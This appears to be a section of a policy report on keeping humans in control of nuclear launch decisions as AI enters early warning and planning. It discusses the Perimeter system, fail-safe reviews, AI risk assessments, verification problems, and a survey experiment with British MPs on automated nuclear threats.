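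Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that Russia has not made the kind of pledge on human control that the United States, China, Britain and France have made. In January 2022 it joined those four countries in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but that declaration does not mention human control. Russia also voted against the UN resolution. InDepthNews reports that it was the only country to oppose the language on AI in earlier NPT drafts, though the United Nations' account of the conference does not identify who objected.

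Russia's refusal to promise human control of its nuclear weapons is not evidence that it has automated its launches. Even the Soviet Perimeter system seems to have left the decision to launch to a person. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it would transfer launch authority to an official in a protected bunker rather than launch by itself.

Such an official would satisfy the wording Biden and Xi agreed on, because a human would decide. But the official would know little beyond what the sensors had registered and that nobody in Moscow was answering. If Perimeter still works this way, Russia could therefore sign the narrow promise without changing the system.

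### Can a person control a launch without controlling the information?

Critics of the narrow rule think a president could approve a launch because machines had produced a false picture of the situation. Isabelle Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, argues that AI could affect how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. She asks what human control would mean if leaders relied on assessments written by AI, or had to rely on them because events moved so fast.

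In a July 2026 speech, published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball fears that the speed of AI will weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. A president in a hurry chooses from options that planners prepared earlier. If software had shaped those options months before the crisis, a rule about the final decision would not apply to the software's role in planning.

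Kimball also quotes the head of STRATCOM, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. The statement shows that AI already contributes to the work of the command that would brief the president, but not that AI interprets missile warnings.

The false alarms of the Cold War partly support the critics. People controlled the launch decision during every one, so all of those command systems would have complied with the narrow rule. The alarms came from faults elsewhere: a computer chip, a test procedure, a satellite's software and a message that never reached a radar crew. The cases also support the rule, because human judgement helped to stop each alarm. An automatic launcher connected to the Soviet satellites in 1983 would have had no basis for rejecting their false warning.

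A defender of the narrow rule can argue that it forbids the most dangerous arrangement in words that everyone understands, because it is clear whether a person has to act before a missile is launched. The word "informing" has no clear limit, as Cotton's use of it showed. Software raises the first alert without human help, so if the broad promise is read literally, the United States was already breaking it when it was made.

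A narrow rule is also easier to negotiate. China accepted one in a short statement with the United States but did not vote for the UN's version. If diplomats insist on a rule that covers every sensor and intelligence report, they may reach no agreement.

This is a good argument for making the narrow promise first but a weak one for stopping there, because a government can also write a clear rule about information. It could promise, for example, that no president will receive a recommendation to launch until a named officer has compared data from two independent kinds of sensor without relying on a display that combines them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

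Under such a rule, officers might not finish the comparison in time during a real attack. A government would have to decide beforehand whether the president should wait if that happened.

### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Some analysts propose judging a command system by its safety, regardless of how it combines people and machines. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in 2024 that nuclear-armed states should learn from civil nuclear power and agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch. American reactor regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

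Since 1968, American weapon designers have had to keep the chance that a warhead will detonate accidentally below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. These limits do not cover the risk that a president will launch a warhead because of a false alarm.

A limit on accidental launches would be useful because it would cover errors wherever they began, including in AI-written intelligence. But if "accidental" meant only a launch that nobody ordered, the limit would not cover a launch that a president ordered after a false warning, which is the case that worries the critics most.

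The limit would also have to be very strict. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such launch in 50 years would be about 36%. If each state's annual risk were one in a million, the chance over 50 years would fall to about 1 in 2,200.

Nobody could confirm such a low risk from experience. Seventy years without an accidental launch rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above about 4%. Ruling out an annual risk above one in a million would take about three million years without a launch. Analysts would therefore have to calculate the risk from estimates for each part of the system, and a small mistake about how the parts fail together could change the result greatly, as in the earlier example with two warning channels.

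The calculation could still help a government compare its system with and without a new AI tool, because many of the doubtful assumptions would be the same in both cases. A government could also set limits on events that happen often enough to count, such as false warnings that lead officers to hold a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater published such figures in 1980 without revealing how the sensors worked.

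### Fail-safe reviews and tests before adoption

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of whether a country's nuclear systems could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in late 2021.

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and to include AI in them. She thinks AI may undermine assumptions that earlier reviewers relied on, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She adds that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI and that its developers generally do not understand nuclear operations; a review panel could include both groups.

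A government can order a review without negotiating with its rivals or showing them its secrets. The review panel could also examine AI used in intelligence and targeting, which a narrow rule requiring human control does not cover. However, engineers may change the software soon after the panel leaves, and officials can ignore its advice. A legislature with access to the secret findings could ask a year later what had changed. Foreign governments could read any public summary but could confirm only that the review had taken place.

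The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard risk assessment before the military adopts an AI tool. Testers would measure how often the tool invents facts, using data like those it would handle in service. They would also stage attacks on it, for example by corrupting its training data. Because they would test it with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, the proposal is closer to the joint-system view than a test of the software alone.

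The assessment would be stricter for early warning and decision support than for modelling how warheads age, since engineers would have time to check for mistakes about an old warhead. The memo also recommends adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that approves military requirements for nuclear weapons. The specialists could then object before the government had spent most of the money.

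One weakness is that STRATCOM would help assess tools it wanted to use. It understands the work better than anyone else, but it might be reluctant to reject a tool that seemed likely to give faster warnings. Outside auditors could check the dates of tests and approvals to make sure no tool entered service before its assessment. They would also need to see the results, because a tool can undergo every required test and still perform badly.

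### More time to decide

The 2022 promises already include "sufficient time," but nobody has defined the term, which makes the promise hard to break. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* credits the review with stating that American forces could withstand an initial attack, which means that a president could wait. But the group objects that the system could still leave the president only about ten minutes to decide.

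A government could replace that phrase with a minimum time, such as thirty minutes between the first warning and any launch. This would make human approval more meaningful, since officers would have time to check the radar data and the president could ask where a claim came from. It would also mean giving up launch under attack, which raises the objections about deterrence discussed earlier.

A written minimum is easy to test in an exercise, but a rival cannot know whether commanders would respect it in a war. Physical delays are easier to verify. In 1997 Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed several, including removing warheads from missiles. Inspectors could check a sample of missiles for warheads.

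The usual objection is that both sides might rush to put the warheads back during a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The proposal also requires inspections, and New START, the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, expired in early 2026.

### What a rival could verify

Software is much harder to inspect than a missile. A missile looks the same whether a president or a program ordered its launch, and engineers could install different software after the inspectors left. A government would also be foolish to show a rival the code that protects its launch orders, since the rival might find a way to block them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo mentions the lack of any means to verify human control as one reason AI could be destabilising.

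| Proposal | How a government could check itself | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of every launch | Test whether any software can send a valid order alone | Published policy, and perhaps a demonstration |
| Limit on accidental-launch risk | Calculate the risk and count serious false alarms | Very little without secret data |
| Fail-safe review | Give an independent panel full access | Whether a review happened, and its public summary |
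| Risk assessment before adoption | Audit the tests and their dates | The published procedure |
| Longer decision time | Time the steps in exercises | Physical changes to missiles, if inspectors have access |

Domestic verification is therefore much more realistic than verification between rivals. The UN resolution asks nuclear-weapon states to report voluntarily on their policies and how they carry them out, which would at least give other governments specific claims to question. A defector or a leak could expose a false report, but the risk of embarrassment is a weak deterrent during a war.

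### Why a leader might want an automatic launcher

Schwartz and Horowitz studied why a state might break the rule on purpose. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. Theorists compare such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that only they can prevent a crash. A leader who hands the decision to a computer does something similar, because fear will not stop the computer from carrying out the threat.

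To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz gave British participants a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

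The experiment involved 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 in 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The second and third studies left out an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
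| Less support for a NATO attack | Yes | Same direction, but could be chance | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Russia seems more likely to launch by mistake | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed a NATO attack when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. It increased neither, perhaps because the nuclear threat alarmed people whether or not it was automated. Automation would therefore have done Russia less political harm than Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted.

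The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. The MPs were less willing to attack but did not think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons, although the theory depends on that belief. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

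There are other reasons for caution. A difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people. Each MP read both versions, in random order, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Real governments would also have some doubt about whether the automatic system was a bluff, but in the study intelligence agencies had confirmed it. An MP with that doubt might have been no more willing to back down than in the other version.

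Even so, the results suggest that a leader could benefit from giving up human control, or from appearing to. Actually automating the launch would be very risky, because between 42% and 47% of the public in the first study still supported a NATO attack, and if NATO attacked, the machine would launch even if Putin no longer wanted it to. A leader might therefore prefer to announce an automatic system but secretly keep a person in control. The rival could not easily tell the difference, so it might back down or automate its own forces in response.

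The existing promises would do little to prevent this because they are political commitments. A government could withdraw from one during a crisis, and the withdrawal would itself be a threat. Leaders do have a strong selfish reason to keep the rule, since few would want to let a machine start a war that could kill them. That reason is weaker for a leader who expects to die in a surprise attack, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.
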